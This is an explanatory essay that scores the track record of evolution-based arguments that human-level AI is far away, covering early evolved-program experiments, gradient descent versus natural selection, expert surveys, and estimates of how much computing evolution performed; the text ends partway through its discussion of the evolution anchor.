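# The track record of evolution-based arguments that human-level AI is far away

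## What evolution-based arguments claim and how to score them

Evolution-based arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) use the history of life to estimate when machines will match human intelligence. People have made them since the late 1950s, most often to conclude that human-level AI is far away. Here, human-level AI means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Many authors have used narrower or broader definitions, which makes a large difference to the dates.

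Evolution-based arguments start from a fact about biology and end with a conclusion about when human-level AI will arrive. A bridge premise connects the biological fact to how long engineers will need. One simple version is that evolution took more than three billion years to produce a human mind and engineers have no much quicker way of finding the design, so human-level AI is centuries away. Hardly anyone disputes the biological fact, but the conclusion follows only if the bridge premise holds. That premise is a claim about engineering, and the fossil record has little bearing on it.

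Evolutionary time has also been used to predict that human-level AI would arrive soon. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports a 1962 prediction by the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good, who called a baby "a product of billions of years of evolution" but added that only a million of those years had passed in human form. Good inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that getting from the lizard to the baby was mostly a matter of money. His guess for the whole undertaking was 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Like the pessimists, Good took evolutionary time as a measure of difficulty, but he reached an early date because he applied it to the last stretch, from lizard to human, which was short.

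Five pessimistic arguments recur:

- Long search: natural selection needed billions of years and an enormous number of organisms to arrive at human intelligence, and no engineering project can afford a search on that scale.
- Luck: human intelligence may have been a freak outcome, and the fact that it happened on Earth is weak evidence that it was likely, because only a planet where it happened has anyone on it to ask.
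- Brain complexity: the brain has so many parts, and scientists understand so few of them, that building anything equivalent must take a very long time.
- Old skills: animals have been refining sight, movement and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities should be much harder to engineer than abstract reasoning, which is recent.
- Inherited knowledge: infants learn quickly because they are born with a great deal already in place, and a machine without that inheritance has to acquire it some other way.

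### The biology and the computing

Natural selection is a search that nobody directs. Organisms differ in ways they can pass on, and differences that help them leave more offspring become more common in the next generation. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes keep supplying new differences, whether or not they are useful. Over many generations, this process has produced eyes, wings and brains. It is also extremely wasteful, because an animal's whole life yields little more information about its genes than the number of its surviving offspring. Programmers have imitated the process in evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by varying them and keeping the better ones.

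Evolution changes genes over generations, whereas learning changes one brain over one lifetime, mostly by altering the connections between nerve cells, and an animal does not pass those changes on in its genes. Both shape a human adult, so it is easy to attribute to one what came from the other. Michie, a pioneer of AI at the University of Edinburgh, pointed out in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) that there are no human amateurs at finding one's way about or at assembling things by hand and eye: "Every man is a Grandmaster at these tasks." He attributed this to practice, since people spend most of their waking lives at these tasks. The old-skills argument explains the same mastery by evolution. If Michie is right, a robot mainly needs a lot of experience, but if the old-skills argument is right, somebody also has to supply or rediscover whatever the genes contribute.

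Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas containing up to trillions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Engineers train them by gradient descent. They run the network on examples and measure its error. They then compute, for every parameter, how the error would change if that parameter rose slightly, and shift all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error. With θ for the parameters, L(θ) for the error and η for a small step size, each update is

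θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ), the gradient, is the list of those rates of change. Training consists of a great many such updates.

Gradient descent gets far more information from each trial than natural selection does. A programmer who tested one small change at a time in a network with a billion parameters would need about a billion trials to learn which way to adjust each one. The standard method for computing the gradient provides the same information with about as much computation as a few trials. This is a reason to doubt that engineers will need as long as evolution did, but it doesn't settle how long they will need. It is also unclear which biological process training resembles. A network learns from examples, as an animal does during its life, but it usually starts with random parameters, whereas an animal starts with traits inherited from its ancestors. Forecasters who compare training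 with evolution and those who compare it with childhood can start from the same biology and predict dates for human-level AI that are decades apart.

Researchers compare brains, evolution and computers by counting arithmetic operations. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a basic arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such steps per second. A computer that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Estimates for biological systems are so uncertain that people mostly argue about orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

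### What "far away" has meant

In 1960, several founders of AI expected success within a generation, and even cautious people gave short dates. The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited a study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He estimated five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and 15 years to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

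The earliest known survey followed in 1972. Michie published estimates from 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or close to machine intelligence, of when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% 20 to 50 years, and 42% more than 50 (the total is 101% due to rounding). Apparently nobody asked them how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves it unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. He offered the numbers only as samples of opinion, because he thought nobody yet had an objective basis for such forecasts.

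Counted from 1972, the brackets end in 1992 and 2022. Between those years, almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*. When 2022 passed without human-level AI, the 32% who had chosen the middle bracket were wrong too. Only the 42% who chose "more than 50 years" were right, and they would have been equally right whether they had 2023 or the year 3000 in mind.

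Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005, so for three decades the evidence about expert opinion consists mostly of individual remarks. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest modern survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The table shows the year by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance of each, alongside the results of two earlier surveys.

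| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two columns describe almost the same event, but their 2023 dates are about 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point for every task 17 years ahead, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years ahead. A writer in 2023 could therefore have accurately cited expert opinion for a date around 2040 or for one in the next century.

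The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the newest expert survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most members of the institute's panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on forecasting questions of all kinds, gave 2047. Because the 2050 figure assumes that the event happens this century, the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40% (half of 80%). The institute set a demanding standard, requiring a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

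These medians depend on who answers. Surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, a weakness listed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation, checked one group's forecasts for 2025. Half of that group expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the group as junior AI professionals, but admits that this is an oversimplification.

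Recent experience suggests that the expert medians tend to be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In the spring 2026 panel, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success, and a model reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. But 18 months is a short record, and experts who underestimate next year's progress on software tasks could still be right about 2050.

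### How to score an argument

Four questions serve for every argument:

1. Was the biological fact right?
2. Was the bridge premise right?
3. Did the argument commit its author to a date, or to an order of events?
4. Did that date or order come true?

An argument gets little credit for a correct biological fact. People who agree about the age of life or the number of cells in a brain still differ by centuries on when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about the bridge premise, which links the biological fact to AI.

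Forecasts with a date and a probability are the easiest to check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave a chance of about 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The question was settled 14 years before the deadline, in November 2026, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

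A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster at 81% scores 0.04, the one at 60% scores 0.16 and the one at 30% scores 0.49. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25. A single event is not enough to tell who forecasts well, but a few dozen can be enough.

"Human-level AI is far away" cannot get a score of this kind because it gives no probability and no date on which to check it. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years", a range that runs until 2477. Without a date, the person scoring the claim can also read "far" as 30 years or as 300, depending on the verdict they want. The surveys limit the plausible readings somewhat. A specialist who called human-level AI far away in 1972, when 42% of those polled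 were already choosing more than 50 years, presumably meant at least that long. But human-level AI has not arrived, so no undated claim that it is distant has strictly been disproved.

A prediction about the order of events can fail much sooner. The old-skills argument implies that machines will master reasoning before they master seeing and moving, which we can compare with what has happened so far. If an author gave no date, it is fair to judge the argument by what it ruled out before human-level AI. If it ruled out nothing, it deserves neither credit nor blame as a forecast, even if the biology is good.

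A forecast can come true even if the reasoning behind it was wrong. Suppose somebody had predicted in 1972 that human-level AI would take more than 50 years because engineers would first have to understand the brain cell by cell. The date would have held, but engineers built the language models of the 2020s without that understanding, and slow computers would explain those 50 years at least as well. Similarly, Good's predicted date of 1978 was badly wrong, but the miss alone doesn't show whether the mistake was in the lizard, the price or the timetable. The bridge premise should therefore be judged separately from the date.

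As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have helped settle mathematical problems that had been open for generations. They also do a growing share of AI research. They still fall short of people on more than a few cognitive tasks, and no machine can do the full range of human physical work. AI companies still rely on human researchers, although Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think AI will probably be able to replace them in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

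## The argument that blind search took too long to repeat

Almost every possible computer program does nothing useful. If a program needs 1,000 particular bits in the right places before it does anything intelligent, random guessing would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, or roughly 10³⁰¹. Natural selection is far better than guessing because it keeps improvements and builds on them, but it still needed billions of years and a planet full of organisms to produce human intelligence.

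The strongest form of the long-search argument starts from the claim that minds are very rare among possible programs. A second claim is that nobody understands intelligence well enough to write one directly, so engineers will have to search as evolution did. The premise linking evolution to engineering is that engineers have no search method much more efficient than natural selection and can't run one on the scale of a planet. People began testing that premise in the 1950s, when they tried to evolve programs on computers.

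### Early attempts to evolve programs

Richard Friedberg was a medical student who spent a summer at IBM. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958), he simulated a simple imaginary computer called Herman and attached a "teacher" and a "learner" to it. A typical task was to read two bits from storage, check whether both were 1, and put the answer in a given place. The learner started with a random program of 64 instructions, ran it, and recorded whether it worked. Each success made the same instructions more likely to appear in the same positions in later trials.

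Friedberg's learning program solved some extremely simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times as long as trying a new random program each time would have. Minsky, one of AI's founders, made that comparison in his survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, improved the system and concluded that grading individual instructions can help a machine learn. Minsky disagreed. The improved versions were still slightly worse than chance, and he thought the changes had only brought the search closer to guessing by making its steps larger and more random.

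Minsky's explanation of how learning can be worse than guessing starts with hill-climbing, which means making a small change, keeping it if the score rises, and repeating. This works if the score changes smoothly, but on hard problems a small change usually makes no difference and occasionally makes a very large one. Minsky called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. A search that moves in small steps therefore keeps testing minor variants of the same failure. Friedberg's learner changed about one instruction at a time, and a broken program with one new instruction is nearly always still broken.

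Minsky also blamed the way the learner assigned credit. Instructions work in groups, so a whole program's success is poor evidence about any single instruction. The clearest success in the follow-up work came when Friedberg and his colleagues split a problem into parts and solved them one after another, without using reinforcement.

John McCarthy had seen much of this coming. McCarthy, in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), noted that among possible programs "the density of interesting behaviors is incredibly low". He was more worried that small, interesting changes in behaviour rarely correspond to small changes in a program. He compared the situation to animals built from blueprints, where a random change to the drawing would usually produce a wart, or parts that fail to meet. He found it very hard to see how genes avoid this. A system that is to evolve intelligence "of human order" should,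 he thought, have at least five features:

1. It can represent every possible behaviour.
2. It can express interesting changes in behaviour simply.
3. It can improve everything except the most routine behaviour, including its own method of improvement.
4. It has some notion of partial success, because outright successes are too infrequent on hard problems.
5. It can create subroutines and reuse them as units.

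McCarthy then set evolution aside and worked on making changes simple to express. He proposed a program that people could improve by telling it things in a formal language.

Lawrence Fogel and his colleagues were more hopeful about evolution. *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (Fogel, Owens and Walsh, 1965) used finite-state machines, which are devices that move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. The researchers mutated a machine at random, ran parent and offspring on the history so far, and kept whichever scored higher to make the next decision. They expanded the work into a book, *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution*, in 1966. *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*, which Fogel later wrote with two co-authors, described the original aim as an alternative way of generating artificial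 intelligence, although the original experiments consisted of predicting sequences.

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes wrote that simulated natural selection had had "no substantial success so far". They attributed this to inadequate models of the world or of evolution, and thought the method might still work. They also considered it dangerous, because a program whose designer did not understand its intelligence might get out of control. They preferred trying to understand what intelligence is, an approach they thought "likely to succeed sooner".

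None of these people derived a date for human-level AI from the difficulty of evolving programs. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that he was about as close to his ultimate goals as the discoverer of static on a comb had been to radio. McCarthy warned that people might not realise how far off human-like learning was, but gave no number of years. Minsky declined to guess about the future, although he believed that an era strongly influenced by intelligent machines was about to begin. Fogel and his colleagues advocated evolution as a method, and McCarthy and Hayes predicted only which method would reach human-level AI first.

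That last prediction has fared badly, because the most capable systems of 2026 came from training large networks that their designers only partly understand. McCarthy and Hayes were right to doubt random mutation, but they did not foresee another way to build intelligence without first understanding it.

### Rare programs and stable parts

The failure of evolved programs also came up in April 1966, when mathematicians, physicists and biologists met at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia to argue about neo-Darwinism, the theory that selection acting on random genetic variation explains evolution. Moorhead and Kaplan (1967) edited the proceedings, *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution*. Murray Eden, an engineer at MIT, pointed out that there are about 10³²⁵ possible protein chains of 250 links, because each link can be any of 20 amino acids. On very generous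 assumptions, he estimated that only about 10⁵² protein molecules had ever existed. He concluded that either useful proteins are extremely common or strong regularities lead from one useful protein to the next, and he thought the evidence was against the first possibility.

Eden also said that attempts to make computers learn by random variation and selection had been "spectacularly unsuccessful", even with billions of variants, though he allowed that the programmers might have set up the problem badly. The mathematician Marcel Schützenberger went further, arguing that a program whose text is changed at random "just jams", with a chance below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of computing anything at all.

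The biologists replied that genes are not like that. Richard Lewontin gave examples of enzymes in which a single changed amino acid shifts the acidity at which they work best without destroying them. C. H. Waddington complained that Schützenberger had left out development, the long process by which genes give rise to a body. Alex Fraser reported that his own computer simulations of genes reached good solutions surprisingly fast. Schützenberger accepted that life works, but wanted a general principle to explain why small changes to genes so often make sense.

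Eden and Schützenberger took the failure of evolved programs as a sign that something was missing from evolutionary theory, and neither was forecasting AI. Proponents of the long-search argument instead take evolution for granted and infer that AI will be slow to arrive. Both inferences depend on how often something that works still works after a small random change. Lewontin's enzymes suggest that this is fairly common in proteins. It was very rare in the computer code of the 1960s, but programmers had chosen that kind of code for their own convenience and could choose another.

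Thomas Ray, a biologist, later did so. He designed a machine language in which mutated programs would often still run, and filled a computer's memory with self-copying programs. His paper *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reported that the programs evolved "unrolling the loop", a trick programmers use to save time by doing several rounds of a repeated job in one pass. Schützenberger's claim that altered programs only jam was therefore too general.

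Rewarding partial success also speeds up the search. *The Genesys System* describes an experiment in which simulated ants had to follow a broken trail on a grid, with turns and gaps that became harder further along. An ant that got a little further than its rivals therefore scored better. From a random start, a large fraction of the ants became nearly perfect within 100 to 200 generations. But following a trail is a tiny problem, and these successes are little evidence of how much computation it would take to evolve anything like a mind.

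Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, had already given a general reason to distrust calculations like Eden's. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep interrupting them, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker puts it down. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so each watch takes 111 small assemblies.

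Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each part. The average number of attempted steps needed to complete n in a row is

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

with p = 0.01. For Tempus, n is 1,000 and a watch takes about 2.3 million steps. For Hora, n is 10 and each assembly takes about 10.6 steps, so a watch takes about 1,170. Hora is roughly 2,000 times as fast. Simon's rougher arithmetic gave about 4,000.

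Simon concluded that the time needed to evolve something complex depends mainly on whether there are stable intermediate forms. The odds against assembling the whole thing at once matter very little if each stage can survive by itself. This makes 10³⁰¹ a poor measure of how hard it is to find a mind. Simon's argument does not supply the intermediate forms, though, and Friedberg's learner had hardly any. Simon also did not calculate how quickly engineers would find them.

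### Versions that bear on the future of AI

The computer scientist Eric Baum made a more sophisticated version of the argument in *What Is Thought?* (2004). The human genome has about three billion letters, which is at most 750 megabytes of information. That is far too little to list the brain's connections, so Baum treated the genome as a compact program that builds a mind. He argued that a short program can cope with an immense variety of situations only if it has captured real structure in the world. Finding such programs is computationally very hard in general, and he held that evolution had done it through a vast search. On this view, most of the computation behind human intelligence happened during evolution rather than within any person's lifetime.

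Baum saw no barrier in principle to machine intelligence, but he expected the computation needed for the search to be the main obstacle and doubted that people could simply write the program by hand. He later proposed that programmers should guide the search with their own understanding. That is a much weaker conclusion than "engineers must repeat evolution". A short program may be hard to find, but it also leaves engineers with less to specify. The code that trains a modern language model is short compared with the trained network, which gets most of its contents from data. If the genome plays a role similar to that of the training code, engineers may need to find only a good learning procedure, and the system could learn the rest from experience.

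The most explicit forecast comes from Rolf Dobelli's 2015 essay for Edge, a website where scientists and writers answer a yearly question. Dobelli used "Alien Thinking" to mean self-aware machine thought radically unlike our own. He argued that people could not design it, so it would have to evolve. He estimated that getting from complex cells to human thought on Earth had required a large part of the planet's biomass, some 500 billion tons of carbon, for about two billion years. A similar process in silicon, he argued, would need 10³⁰ microscopic processors covering the globe. He saw no reason why it should run more than 100 to 1,000 times faster than biology, so it would still take roughly a million years. He concluded that self-aware AI would not arrive "in literally a thousand years", though he added that he might be wrong.

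Dobelli's estimate of a million years depends almost entirely on the speed-up he assumed. Dividing two billion years by 1,000 gives two million years, but dividing by 100 million gives 20 years. Dobelli admitted that too little was known about evolution in silicon to say how fast it would be, and he based his upper limit on little more than the idea that software must eventually move atoms around. He also ruled out design by quoting Orgel's second rule, a saying among biologists that evolution is smarter than you are. The rule is a good warning against assuming that an odd feature of an organism is pointless, but it is not evidence about how fast engineers work.

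The headline forecast can't be judged yet, because the thousand years have barely begun and there is no agreed test for self-awareness. But Dobelli also wrote that AI of the familiar, human-designed kind would always provide solutions for "a narrow domain". General-purpose models that both write software and work on open mathematical problems proved that wrong within about ten years.

### Why training is faster than mutation

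Minsky's account of hill-climbing contains an assumption that turned out to be very important. He imagined a black box with adjustable inputs and a score, and stated that without a mathematical description of the box "we cannot use differentiation". The searcher has to nudge each input and see how the score changes. Natural selection is limited in much the same way, since it acts on how organisms fare, without using a formula that connects genes to survival.

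For a model with d parameters, nudging them one at a time takes about d trials to find the gradient. Trying random directions doesn't avoid the problem. If u is a random direction of length 1 and g is the gradient, the average squared slope along u is

E[(g · u)²] = |g|² / d

For small steps on a smooth surface, the progress from a step of well-chosen size is proportional to the square of the slope in that step's direction. With d parameters, a search that tries one random direction at a time therefore makes about 1/d as much progress per step as one that follows the gradient. With a billion parameters, it is about a billion times slower.

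The people who train a neural network know every multiplication and addition in it, so they can use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus, starting from the error and working backwards through the layers. Backpropagation does about two multiplications on the way back for each one on the way forward, so computing a gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion. It also deals with much of Minsky's credit problem, because it computes how much a small change to each parameter would change the error.

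Backpropagation would be little use on a mesa, where the slope is zero. Neural networks avoid most of this problem because their parameters are continuous, so a slight change to a parameter normally changes the output slightly. This is close to what McCarthy wanted when he asked for simple ways to express interesting changes. Language models also get partial credit on every word, whereas Friedberg's learner got none for being slightly less wrong. If a model raises the probability of the correct next word from 1% to 1.1%, its error falls a little, even though its guess would almost certainly still have been wrong.

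Minsky doubted that any one simple mechanism, including hill-climbing, would be enough to build a general problem-solver, and he did not expect statistical learning to play a central part. He was right that several mechanisms would be needed, since today's systems combine training with search, tools and a lot of hand-written software, but he was wrong about statistical learning. He had also pointed out that hill-climbing might become feasible if people found a better way of connecting similar solutions, and neural networks provided one.

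The physicist David MacKay calculated how fast selection gathers information in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a genome has G bits, and fitness is the number of good ones. Parents produce twice as many offspring as the environment can support, and the fitter half survive. Selecting half the offspring provides about one bit of information, and an asexual population gains at most about one bit per generation. Sex combines good genes from different parents, which raises the rate to the order of √G bits per generation. For a genome with 100 million relevant bits, that is around 10,000 bits.

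A language model can get a comparable amount of feedback from a few pages of text. If it gives equal probability to 50,000 possible word fragments, learning which one comes next provides almost 16 bits. Much of that is noise or repetition, so the model retains only a fraction. But it may train on trillions of fragments, and it doesn't have to wait for a generation to grow up between updates. MacKay's limits suggest that evolution took so long partly because selection passes on so little information, which is not evidence about how rare minds are.

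In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant formalized the comparison between evolution and learning. He modelled evolution as a process that can generate a modest number of variants and compare their overall performance, but cannot examine what happened in individual cases. He proved that anything such a process can evolve with feasible resources can also be learned from examples with feasible resources, though some things that can feasibly be learned this way cannot feasibly evolve.

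Parity functions are easy for some methods to learn but hard for evolution. The task is to say whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s in a secret set of positions. A learner that sees slightly more examples than there are positions can usually recover the secret set by solving linear equations. An evolving population gets stuck because, on random strings, every wrong set scores exactly the same as guessing, so the fitness landscape is flat except for a single peak. Gradient descent also does badly on large parity problems, for similar reasons, so it doesn't work on every flat landscape.

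If Valiant's model is roughly right about how brains came to exist, then learning algorithms can in principle reach whatever evolution reached without an astronomical increase in computation. But "feasible" in his sense means only that the computation required grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem, which can still be far more than anyone could perform in practice.

A defender of the long-search argument can fairly object that gradient descent only adjusts the parameters of a design that people have already chosen. Evolution also had to find the design, including the brain's learning rules. People find AI designs largely by trial and error too, but they don't search blindly. They can test an idea on a small model before training a large one, quickly combine ideas from separate projects, and switch to a completely different approach without needing every version in between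 to work.

Engineers also start with the results of evolution's search. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so nobody has to rediscover language or arithmetic. Such systems arguably borrow their intelligence from evolution, but this hardly matters for a forecast, because engineers already have the text to use. The bridge premise that engineers have no search much more efficient than natural selection is false.

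### Evolutionary search with a head start

Evolutionary algorithms have become much more useful, mostly because engineers no longer make the changes blindly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) keeps a collection of programs and shows some of the better ones to a language model, which proposes edits. An automatic test scores each new program, and the good ones join the collection. Novikov and colleagues used it to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires when applied twice. They also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

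The language model separates this from Friedberg's experiment. It has learned from a great deal of human code which changes are likely to make sense, so a large share of its proposals at least run. Selection still matters, because Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they removed the evolutionary part and kept asking for improvements to the same starting program. Results were also worse with a smaller language model. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange and colleagues, 2025) chose parent programs better and made fewer redundant proposals. It reached a record result on a circle-packing problem after testing only about 150 programs, compared with the billions that Eden's unsuccessful programmers had gone through.

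These systems need a test that scores programs automatically, which is easy to write for matrix multiplication but very hard to write for good judgement. They also depend on language models already trained by gradient descent. They are therefore poor evidence that mutation and selection alone could produce a mind in reasonable time.

Random mutation works surprisingly well on a network that has already been trained. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted language models with billions of parameters by adding random noise to all the parameters at once, scoring the results and moving towards the better variants. This method beat standard reinforcement learning on a reasoning task with only 30 variants per round. The calculation above would suggest that 30 variants per round are hopelessly few in a space with billions of dimensions.

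*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi and colleagues, 2023) offers a likely explanation. After a model's main training, only a few directions may matter much for a new task, and how long the search takes depends on that number instead of on d. So the search is slower by a factor of d when most directions matter, and a good starting point can remove most of that slowdown. Evolution had a similar advantage in its later stages, since the last few million years of human evolution began with an ape's brain.

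### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues tried to rule out learning as a route to human-level AI. They imagined an engineer working under ideal conditions, who can use any learning method and as many samples of human behaviour as time allows. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to produce a program of limited size that responds to new situations in a human-like way somewhat more often than chance.

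Van Rooij and colleagues showed that a fast general solution to this problem would also give a fast randomised solution to a large family of hard problems known as NP. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such solution exists. If so, the time needed would grow faster than any power of the size of the situations, and the problem would soon be too large for any possible computer. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that AI systems built in the near future could only be "decoys" of human cognition. If their argument is right, faster search of the kind described above would not help.

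Michael Guerzhoy (2024) disputes van Rooij and colleagues' proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. The hardness result applies to a learner that must handle a very broad class of possible behaviours, including some constructed to be hard to learn. Guerzhoy argues that the proof assumes without justification that human behaviour, one particular case, is as hard to learn as the whole class. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that it is among the hard cases, and considering the biases of actual learning systems, which find some patterns much more easily than others.

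Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as a forecast. Packing suitcases as tightly as possible is also a hard problem in general, but people still manage to pack. The proof also concerns programs that respond as people would, whereas human-level AI only has to perform as well as people do. It could, for example, prove a theorem by a method no human would have chosen.

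## The estimate of how much computing evolution did

Dobelli measured evolution's search in tons of carbon and billions of years, but forecasters need a figure in FLOP to compare it with training a neural network. Published estimates vary from about 10³⁵ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP, mostly because forecasters disagree about what to count.

### Counting neurons

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) made one estimate of how much computing evolution did. They were examining the optimistic argument that, because evolution produced human intelligence, engineers could do the same by running evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers. They asked how fast the computers would have to be.

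They first excluded the parts of evolution that a programmer could skip. Computers run on electricity, so programmers don't have to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, although much of natural selection may have gone into developing them. If the insights needed for AI are found in nervous systems, the relevant history is less than a billion years long and involves far fewer organisms. The world contains about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and other simple cells, but only around 10¹⁹ insects.

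An evolutionary algorithm also has to test each variant, which usually takes most of the computation. Testing a candidate for intelligence plausibly means letting its brain develop, learn and act, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals. They gave every insect the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous because most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. Humans add little to the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

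The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Shulman and Bostrom imagined running a billion years of evolution in one year, so every neuron has to run a billion times faster than in life. The required speed is

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × cost per neuron

and their costs per neuron give these results:

| Type of simulation | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed required (FLOP/s) |
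| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Neuron with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom gave the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be about 10³⁴. A lower end of 10³¹ would mean simulating a neuron with only one arithmetic operation every 17 minutes.

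The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Ordinary computers had recently become ten times as fast about every 6.7 years, and Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century at that rate would not close the gap. A century of such growth would multiply speed by about 10¹⁵, which is just about enough to reach their printed minimum of 10³¹ FLOP/s. Computers would still be a thousand times too slow for the corrected minimum, so their conclusion fits the corrected figure better than the printed one.

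They then listed reasons why an engineer could manage with much less:

- Intelligence costs energy and can delay maturity, so selection often works against it.
- Where animals tend to die young, learning has little time to pay off.
- Populations get stuck on designs that every small change makes worse. An engineer could notice this and change the search, or set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests.
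- Much of selection goes into contests that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as those between parasites and immune systems.
- The same lethal mutations keep recurring, and natural selection makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations.

An engineer could probably also judge a candidate without simulating its entire life. But Shulman and Bostrom had no good way to estimate the total saving, and wrote that it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude".

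That admission matters more than the estimate itself. Reducing 10³⁴ FLOP/s by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10²⁹, which was far beyond any computer, while reducing it by 25 leaves 10⁹, which a desktop computer could manage by about 2000. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether such a project would be impossible this century or was already possible on a desktop computer, so Shulman and Bostrom left open whether computers would soon be fast enough.

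### The evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses a similar estimate in a full forecast of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The forecast, Biological Anchors for short, uses several biological quantities to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. The largest estimate, the evolution anchor, assumes that training takes as much computation as all animal nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans.

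Shulman and Bostrom estimated a speed for a one-year run, whereas Cotra estimated a total. It has three factors:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

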